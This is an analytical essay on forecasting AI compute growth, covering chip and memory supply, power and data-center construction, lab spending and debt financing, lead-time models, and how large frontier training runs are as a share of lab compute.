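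Supply, rather than demand, seems to limit NVIDIA's sales. According to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), when the outlook was still for 70% revenue growth, Kress called it supply-constrained and said that customer forecasts pointed to growth doubling. NVIDIA could supply 85% of what its customers wanted if that meant revenue would double, or 71% if it meant the growth rate would double to 140%. Buyers sometimes ask for more than they need during a shortage, so real demand may be lower than their forecasts.

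High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one reason supply falls short. The HBM market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but newer chips also need more of it. The H200 has 141 GB, compared with 80 GB in the equally fast H100, and Blackwell Ultra has about 100 GB more than Blackwell. If memory output doubled while each chip needed 1.5 times as much, manufacturers could make only a third more chips.

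In the longer term, chip production may be limited by the extremely complex extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print circuits on wafers for the most advanced chips. Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Europe 2031, which draws on Dean's work, projects that growth in AI capacity in gigawatts will slow from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031.

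Europe 2031 also calculates a ceiling, assuming there will be around 700 EUV machines by 2031. In theory, these could make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI capacity from 2026 onward. If half of their output went to AI, the figure would be 390 to 430 GW, which Europe 2031 calls a conservative upper bound. Its own forecast of 373 GW is below that range.

The margin depends heavily on that one-half. About 30 GW of the 373 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so the machines have to supply the other 343 GW, which would take an average of 39% to 44% of their total output over the whole period. AI's share was tiny in 2023, and phones, computers and ordinary memory need the same machines. If the share starts well below 40%, it will have to rise well above that by 2031. The ceiling therefore allows the forecast, but it is low enough that forecasters need to account for it.

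The ceiling also applies to gigawatts rather than computing operations. More efficient chips will keep raising the compute from each gigawatt even if lithography limits the number of chips.

### Checking load forecasts against chip supply

Chip supply also provides a check on electricity forecasts. In a 2025 report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a US advocacy group, the consultancy London Economics International compared the data center growth that US utilities and grid operators expected by 2030 with the number of chips the world was likely to produce. The forecast growth would have required about 90% of the new chip supply, although the US accounted for less than half of world chip demand. London Economics concluded that the load forecasts were unrealistic.

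The conclusion is sound, but the forecasts may have been less inflated than this comparison suggests. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. If the US keeps that share, a forecast that requires 90% should be cut by a fifth. If its share falls to 50%, the cut should be over two-fifths. The comparison also depends on the supply forecast. Dean's gigawatt figures from the same year were much too low, and a similar error in a supply forecast would make even an accurate load forecast look far too high.

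Some recent load forecasts fail the check by a wide margin. The version of ERCOT's forecast that counts every load backed by a utility's attestation reaches 278 GW in 2029. Subtracting today's record peak of 91 GW and the roughly one-tenth of new requests that are not for data centers leaves about 170 GW of new data center load. That is half of the AI capacity that Europe 2031 expects the whole world to add by 2031, and Texas would have it two years sooner. Some of the 170 GW would be ordinary cloud data centers, but not nearly enough to make the figure plausible.

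### What happens to the chips when a site fails

The amount of compute running in the world is limited by the number of chips that manufacturers have delivered or the number that powered buildings can hold, whichever is smaller.

Suppose in some year manufacturers deliver chips that need 30 GW, and developers finish buildings for 36 GW. If a 4 GW campus fails, the remaining buildings can still hold every chip. The campus's owner loses 4 GW, other companies get the chips, and world compute stays the same. Discounting the campus is therefore correct in a forecast for its owner, but subtracting it from the world total would produce an undercount.

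Europe 2031 keeps its world total fixed for this reason. This is also why forecasts from chip production have done well while many announced sites have slipped. For example, when OpenAI gave up its planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took the adjacent site, and the chips for OpenAI could go elsewhere.

The argument holds only if customers want the chips and can pay for them. NVIDIA seems able to lose some orders and still sell all its chips. Kress expects AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of its business next year, according to Fortune. If they halved their orders, total demand would fall by about an eighth, slightly less than the 15% NVIDIA could not meet under the more cautious reading of its customers' forecasts. A deeper cut, or one that spread to the cloud companies, would leave chips unsold.

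It also requires spare buildings with power. In the same example, suppose developers finish buildings for only 26 GW. Chips for 4 GW then sit unused, and losing the 4 GW campus lowers world compute by the full 4 GW. Europe 2031 allows for this in a footnote, which says that European sites might bring compute online sooner if they could get power faster than sites elsewhere.

### Whether chips or power will be scarcer

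The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Assuming a one-quarter lag, companies would install about 23 million H100e during the year. That is 27 GW at Blackwell's power needs, with about 19 GW in the US if the country keeps its usual share. But SynMax expected only about 10 GW of new US data centers to open in 2026, and Jefferies found 12 GW under construction.

Several things could explain the gap. Owners can put new chips in existing buildings, chips usually draw less than their rated power, and construction surveys miss some projects. Some chips may also be waiting for electricity, as at Meta's Prometheus, where finished tents stood without power. A large worldwide stockpile seems unlikely, because the biggest buyers put Rubin into production within a month. Rental prices for chips rose about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which shows that chips in operation are scarce but not whether the shortage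 is of chips or of power.

Whether chips or power will limit compute in 2027 depends on whose construction forecast is right. If sales grow 2.5-fold again, manufacturers will sell about 73 million H100e. Rubin chips at the 1,800 W setting would need about 37 GW to provide that much compute. The 50 GW of new capacity that SemiAnalysis forecasts would be more than enough, even if less efficient Blackwell chips provided a quarter of the compute. Chip supply would then be the limit, and site failures totaling several gigawatts would only change where the chips are installed.

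Jefferies considers 15 to 20 GW a year realistic for the US. Dividing by the US share of 72% gives 21 to 28 GW worldwide, enough to power only 57% to 76% of the chips. In that case, each gigawatt lost would reduce the world's running compute by about 2 million H100e, and site discounts would apply in full.

Even then, power would limit compute less than these figures suggest. A gigawatt of Hopper chips provides about 586,000 H100e, and replacing them with Rubin chips would raise that to 2 million without any new power. Owners would have a strong reason to replace them if new chips were sitting in storage. Any stored chips would also wait only until the next buildings opened. If the average lag at the end of 2026 were two quarters instead of one, about 31 million H100e would be running instead of 39 million, a fifth less.

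A world forecast should therefore estimate chips and powered buildings separately for each year and use the lower figure. A site discount makes sense for a forecast based on chip production only in years when the figure for buildings is lower.

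## What spending plans, financing and lead times show

Companies have to pay for chips and buildings before earning anything from them, so forecasters can also start from planned spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 26 GW.

Spending is easy to predict a few months ahead. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the actual figure at $156.1 billion. The quarter was half over when Epoch AI made the projection, so this was not a hard test. Extending the same trend gives about $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. A trillion dollars would pay for only about half of the 50 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027. Landlords, smaller cloud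 companies and Chinese buyers would have to supply most of the remaining $900 billion.

### A year for every tenfold increase

Forecasts for 2030 and later usually extend a growth trend. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this makes the forecasts too high, because an AI company's compute grows more slowly as it gets larger.

Part of their argument is that investors prefer to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to see what each step earns before paying for the next, because nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Buyers of compute are cautious too. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks losing some customers for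 a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand.

The other part is about lead time, the time between deciding to build capacity and first using it. A small order can use existing chips and buildings, but a large order requires new ones.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Lead time | Example or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 | Google Cloud needs at most three days' notice |
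| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | sites for hundreds of thousands of chips |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | large US power plants have taken 2 to 6 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive |
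| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | about 3 years of construction at TSMC's Arizona site, plus permits |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases, and the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years. Edelman and Ho therefore estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

They apply this to OpenAI, which they say had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. Its yearly compute spending had risen 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

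The five-year delay may look too long, because $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 tenfold increases. It arises because each round of investment waits for the previous one, so every round starts late by the sum of all earlier delays. Edelman and Ho do not give a formula, but a simple one comes close to their dates. Let *n* be the number of 2.2-fold increases. Without delays, each would take a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one (0.34 on a logarithmic scale), so each increase makes the next one take 0.34 years longer. The total time in years is then roughly

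t = n + 0.17 × n²

Reaching $1 trillion takes 5.3 increases. The first term gives 5.3 years and the second adds 4.9, for a date of 2035 or 2036.

The argument concerns a company's total compute. Edelman and Ho thought that laboratories could still increase the compute of their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total.

### Objections to the lead-time model

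Edelman and Ho discuss several objections. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding. A government-backed crash program could speed up construction, and eventually robots could too. Better benchmarks might also help investors predict what a model will earn before deployment.

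They reply that none of this is likely to shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown. They accept that the effect could be half as large, but here they compare four months per tenfold increase with eight months, rather than with the one year they use elsewhere. Halving the one-year figure in the formula moves the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2033.

The build times that Epoch AI has since observed mostly support the table, with Colossus 2 as the one clear exception.

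The assumption that companies wait for one data center to be finished before ordering the next is weaker. If they order the next one during construction, the delays don't accumulate. A $1 trillion cluster would then have a lead time 1.8 years longer than a $15 billion one and would arrive around 2032 or 2033. The 2035 date therefore depends as much on how cautious investors are as on how long construction takes.

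The starting figure also seems low. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which would cost about $72 billion to build at $38 billion per gigawatt. Starting from $72 billion, the same formula reaches $1 trillion in 2031.

### Spending has sped up instead

The predicted slowdown has not happened yet. In November 2026, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Under the formula above, OpenAI's spending could have only about doubled.

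Investors could see returns before new data centers were finished, because revenue from existing models was already rising sharply. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

The laboratories could also skip the lead time by renting suitable capacity that others had started building earlier. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so there was plenty left to rent.

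That will not last. If the two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total grows 2.6-fold, they will use 80% of it in a little over three years. After that they can grow only as fast as chip factories and power supplies do, and those have the longest lead times in the table. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The slowdown may therefore only have been postponed.

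Growth in spending also overstates growth in compute when prices rise. According to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion in third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending went on short-term commitments, which cost much more than the same compute under multi-year contracts.

### Whether lenders will pay for it

A shortage of lenders could constrain a laboratory before a shortage of sites does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines this possibility for Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of US computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify $49.7 billion of debt financing for the plan. Lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

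Lenders committed $34.5 billion of the debt for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

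These guarantees lower the interest rate on the debt. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Lenders without the guarantee are also repaid last, which raises their rate, so Broadcom's support accounts for at most the 2.75-point difference. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute.

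Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit compute growth at the leading laboratories in the near term. This is convincing for a few gigawatts, but less so for the plans that follow. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW through 2028. Unguaranteed debt made up only 13% of the funding for the TPUs. At that ratio, suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion for 20 GW, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

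Some later figures are less favorable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. Compute costs were 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Epoch AI expected five of the largest companies that supply the laboratories to be investing more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth will depend more on borrowing or cash reserves. According to 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, Bernstein sees little near-term risk for the big cloud companies and worries more about specialist providers that depend on expensive loans.

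For now, physical inputs seem to be the tighter limit. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute in September. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 GW of OpenAI's own chips in its 2027 fiscal year, but warns that land, power and buildings will determine when the chips start running.

Forecasters should discount a financing pledge according to how binding it is. NVIDIA's letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), whereas Anthropic's $50 billion plan attracted almost the full amount in debt. Even fully financed chips arrive gradually. The TPU lenders release money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives and expect to have paid out $24 billion by summer 2027, so a forecast for that date should include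 about 70% of the chips.

### How OpenAI's targets have changed

OpenAI has published or leaked several totals for its future spending:

| Date | Total | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 2025 to 2033 | AI infrastructure |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | compute |
| July 2026, press reports | $750 billion | to 2030 | compute |
| July 2026, company presentation | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | compute and infrastructure |

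OpenAI's $600 billion target is 57% below the earlier $1.4 trillion figure, but it may not have been a cut. *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (史, 2026) points out that the two totals cover different periods and different kinds of spending. If OpenAI spent $16 billion in 2025 and $50 billion in 2026, its annual spending would then have to grow by 34% a year for the total to reach $1.4 trillion in 2033. Only about $490 billion of that would fall between 2026 and 2030, so the $600 billion target would be an increase.

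The later revisions all went up. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes a 25% increase. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) calculates a 43% increase from the February target to the presentation, but notes that the broader definition could account for part of it. Over the same months, OpenAI's projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion because partners are financing much of the construction.

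Higher spending does not necessarily mean more compute. If the 30% rise in chip rental prices applied to everything OpenAI buys, it would need $780 billion to buy what $600 billion would have bought before. Its long contracts probably protect it from much of the increase, but higher prices could still account for part of the revision.

The revisions therefore provide no evidence that OpenAI's totals are inflated, but a plan that keeps growing can still fall short. Signed contracts are a better test. Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by the end of 2030, which is 82% of the $750 billion plan and 72% of the $856 billion one. This assumes that every contract runs on schedule. If they all slipped by a year, the total would fall by at most $184 billion, Bernstein's highest yearly figure (for 2031), leaving at least $430 billion, or about half of the $856 billion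 plan.

A factor of 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore reasonable for OpenAI's spending plan through 2030 if it signs no more contracts. The yearly timing is less certain than the total, because OpenAI has given no timetable for its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft.

OpenAI's plan also includes a slowdown. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, a total of $856 billion implies growth of about 65% a year, compared with a tripling in 2026. The lead-time formula gives almost the same average growth for 2025 to 2030. A forecaster who subtracts another slowdown from the plan would therefore count the slowdown twice.

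OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts seems to be on course so far. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity has to grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW in 2025, reaching 4.8 GW at the end of 2026. Outside forecasts for that date are 5 to 6 GW.

### A discount that grows with distance

The discount on announced capacity should grow with the time left until the promised date, rather than stay a fixed percentage. A campus due next year usually has a site, a power contract and a half-finished building, while one due in 2031 may still lose any of them.

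The next table compares a fixed factor of 0.5 with three factors that fall over time. The yearly factor of 0.76 comes from the five sites that Epoch AI forecast nine months ahead. Applying it again for each further year is an assumption. The last two columns show the lead-time formula's result divided by plain 2.2-fold growth.

| Years ahead | Fixed | 0.76 per year | Lead-time formula | Lead-time formula, half effect |
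|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Suppose a company plans to add 2 GW a year for five years. Over the full period, the fixed factor leaves 5 GW of the 10 GW and the yearly factor leaves 4.7 GW. After two years, however, the fixed factor leaves only 2 GW and the yearly factor 2.7 GW. A forecaster using the fixed factor would undercount the compute available for the next training runs by a quarter and overcount the additions in the last three years.

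The lead-time columns apply only to forecasts that extend a trend, because a dated plan already allows for construction. OpenAI's new site in Effingham County, Georgia, has a contract for 3.2 GW of power that arrives between 2028 and 2032, so adding a lead-time delay would count the same years twice. The forecaster should discount this capacity only for the risk that the power or the buildings come later than the contract dates. The forecaster should also check the $20 billion that OpenAI announced for the site against the planned capacity, because 3.2 GW would cost about $122 billion with chips included.

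New contracts raise a company's total, which offsets the discount on capacity already announced. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That $451.6 billion would cover spending growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year from the current rate of about $40 billion a year. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would use it up in about two years. Its contracts for 2030 are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast, even if some of them fail. A forecast for the whole company should discount distant contracts more heavily, but also add an allowance for contracts not yet signed. A forecast for a single site needs only the discount.

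## What laboratories' disclosures show about the size of training runs

Laboratories use some of their chips to answer users' requests and others to run experiments, generate training data or train smaller models. The largest training run gets only part of what is left. In the conversion formula, *g* is the share of a laboratory's chips given to one run. The one-gigawatt example set *g* to 1, but for most of Anthropic's recent models it seems to have been a few percent at most.

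### How laboratories divide their compute

In the most detailed outside estimate, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion. About $500 million of this, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's total cloud bill as $6.8 billion, so final runs made up about 7% of it.

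A final run is the one that produced the released version of a model. Epoch AI excludes "derisking" runs, which test a design before the company commits to it. The $500 million figure also depends on outside estimates of each model's training cost. If those estimates were too high, the true share was below 7%.

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 divides the leading company's compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
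|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving users | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this division a best guess rather than an informed forecast. For 2024, the first four rows, which cover research and development, add up to 65%, roughly in line with Epoch AI's figure of 74% of OpenAI's bill. But Dean's 40% for training is more than five times Epoch AI's 7%, partly because Dean counts work on models that OpenAI had not yet released.

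Training compute can grow even as its share of a company's compute falls. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. In this forecast, the company has 15 million H100e by the end of 2027, and 20% of that is 30 times what it used for training in 2024. Dean expects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, to fall from 24% of the company's compute in 2024 to 1% by then. Most of the rest of training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed.

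OpenAI's compute has grown slightly faster than Dean's rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year.

Anthropic has begun to publish its own compute allocation figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company tracks compute partly because it is among the easiest inputs to verify, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12%. Neither figure gives the share used for training runs, and a single week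 could easily fall between two large training runs.

### Anthropic's December 2026 statement

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

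| Training run or site | Operations (10^26) |
|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 1 |
| Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 5 |
| 1 GW of Blackwell for 90 days, at the 16-bit speed NVIDIA measured | 23 |
| Largest run by February 2026 in Dean's forecast | 40 |
| 1 GW of Blackwell for 90 days, at 40% of 8-bit peak | 53 |

An undiscounted gigawatt implies more than 50 times the training compute of a typical Claude model. Replacing optimistic assumptions about chip speed with NVIDIA's measured 16-bit speed lowers the ratio to 23. Even at that speed, a 1 GW site could perform 10^26 operations in four days. Over 90 days, the same run would need only about 15,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 3% of the roughly 1.2 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

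A run of this size is also cheap for a company like Anthropic. On H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. That is 1.4% of the nearly $10 billion that, by You's estimate, Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Dean forecast that the leading company would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, which is almost exactly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's typical runs are as small as Anthropic's, nearly all of the fortyfold error comes from the assumption that 40% of those chips would train one model for more than half a year.

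### How outsiders overestimated

Public records of training compute were better when laboratories published more about their models. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Since early 2025, it has had only limited data on closed models, so estimators have had to infer training compute from prices, profit margins and chip counts.

Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, had used this kind of reasoning to estimate 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. A standard rule shows how sensitive such estimates are:

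training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the numbers inside the model used to process each token, or piece of text. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov's guess fell to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter as much. To keep the new guess consistent with Anthropic's profit margins, Nesov only had to assume that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently. Estimates made this way can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of four.

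### Why the runs are so small

Serving users gives a laboratory a strong reason to keep its models small. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model half the size costs half as much to serve. If the text per parameter stays the same, it also takes only a quarter of the compute to train. (Laboratories often train small models on extra text, which offsets some of this saving.)

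Serving a model soon takes more compute than training it did. Dean estimated that OpenAI processed about 2 trillion tokens a day in 2024. At that volume, serving a model with 450 billion active parameters for 40 days would take as many operations as training it. Dean also assumed that chips reach only about 10% of their peak speed when serving, compared with 30% to 40% in training. Measured in chip-hours, serving would therefore overtake training within two weeks.

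Better algorithms make these small models good enough to sell. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress roughly triples what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, with a range of two to six times. At a threefold rate, a laboratory could match Grok 4 with 10^26 operations about a year and a half after Grok 4's release, or in less than a year at a sixfold rate. But algorithms alone don't explain why training runs use so much less compute than a 1 GW site could supply, because a laboratory could have used the same gains to train a much better model with more compute.

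RL has also improved models without a larger pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Since Anthropic's count includes RL, RL doesn't account for the missing compute.

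Laboratories use some of their compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI tools double what researchers can do but compute stays fixed, progress rises by only 46%, whereas doubling both doubles progress. A laboratory therefore has good reason to give its researchers more chips as they become more productive.

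OpenAI's 2024 division of compute helps show how much of the gap these other uses explain. At NVIDIA's measured 16-bit speed, a gigawatt of Blackwell performs 9.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If final runs get 7% of that, they total 6.5 × 10^26 operations, or an average of slightly under 10^26 for each of seven models. But Anthropic already had an estimated 1.4 GW of IT power at the end of 2025 and has grown quickly since, so either its final runs got well under 7% of its compute, or a few of its models used far more than 10^26 operations.

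### What the statement leaves out

Kaplan's statement covers *most* of the year's models, but a forecast of the largest training run depends on the exceptions. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have used more than 10^26, and considers 3 × 10^26 possible for the first Fable model.

It also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

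It is also hard to define which operations count toward a model when it builds on another. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep training older models instead of starting again, and that one Opus model may have learned partly from Mythos. A company that counted only the last stage would leave out most of the compute behind the finished model. It is similarly unclear whether to count the compute used to generate data, which Dean lists separately from training.

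Anthropic's results make very large estimates for other laboratories less believable, but they cover only one company. A company with more chips or fewer customers could choose a much larger run.

### How training runs can grow faster than capacity

Because training runs use a small share of available compute today, they could grow suddenly. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e. Running at 21% of their 8-bit peak, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 15 times as many as a 10^26 run, without any new construction.

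Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had similar room for larger training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that it could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days GPT-4 took. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so 70 such runs would equal one run of about 1.4 × 10^27. Lee expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI has since moved its projected completion date for that site to May 2028.

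Suppose a laboratory's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and the share it uses for its largest training run rises from 5% to 20% over two years (both shares are invented). Its total compute would grow about 12-fold and its largest run about 46-fold. A forecaster who held the share at 5% would underestimate the run's compute by a factor of four. The share cannot keep rising for long, though, because each additional chip must be diverted from serving customers or running experiments. In 2025, Edelman and Ho expected this source of growth to last only another year or two.

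OpenAI's record shows that pretraining can follow capacity only loosely. Its compute grew about 17-fold during 2024 and 2025, but the loss figures it published in November 2026 show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss across OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

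The loss figures can't show whether OpenAI used larger runs, better methods or both. They also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact rate is uncertain. But OpenAI had the chips for much larger runs throughout the flat period, and a forecaster who projected the flat trend forward would have missed the change.

Anthropic may be about to make a similar jump. It has postponed a large pretraining run to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Nesov's earlier figure for a 2027 model was 6 × 10^27. Even the lower figure is weak evidence, given how far off the Opus estimate was, but a run of that size would still use at least 15 times as much compute as most of this year's Claude models did.

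Agreements to slow AI development could also make a sudden jump in compute possible. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies move compute away from research that makes models more capable. In its example, this research takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% under the agreement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that companies could later move the compute back, causing a spike in progress. In the first paper's example, moving it back would immediately raise compute for this research 3.3-fold.

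### How long a run can usefully last

A laboratory can also do more training with the same chips by running them longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are wasteful, because a laboratory that started later could use better chips and algorithms.

A simple calculation shows where the nine months come from. Suppose the model has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives a longer run, but with older technology. Epoch AI's estimates have chips improving 1.35-fold a year for the same money and algorithms threefold, or 4.05-fold together. For a run lasting *T* years, the useful compute is then proportional to

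T ÷ 4.05^T

This is largest when *T* is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the optimal length of a training run. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same formula gives 5.7 months. Dean's forecast includes a run from April 2026 to March 2027, which is about three months longer than Epoch AI's median.

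Extending the 90-day example to 8.6 months would multiply its operations by 2.9, but a laboratory can make that gain only once. Epoch AI expects typical runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. After that, growth in training compute would slow from four- to fivefold a year to roughly three- to three-and-a-half-fold unless laboratories used more chips.

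The limit is flexible. Epoch AI notes that laboratories can add new chips during a run. If they also keep improving an existing model with new methods, as Nesov suspects, they don't have to choose between a long run and current algorithms.

### Training across several sites

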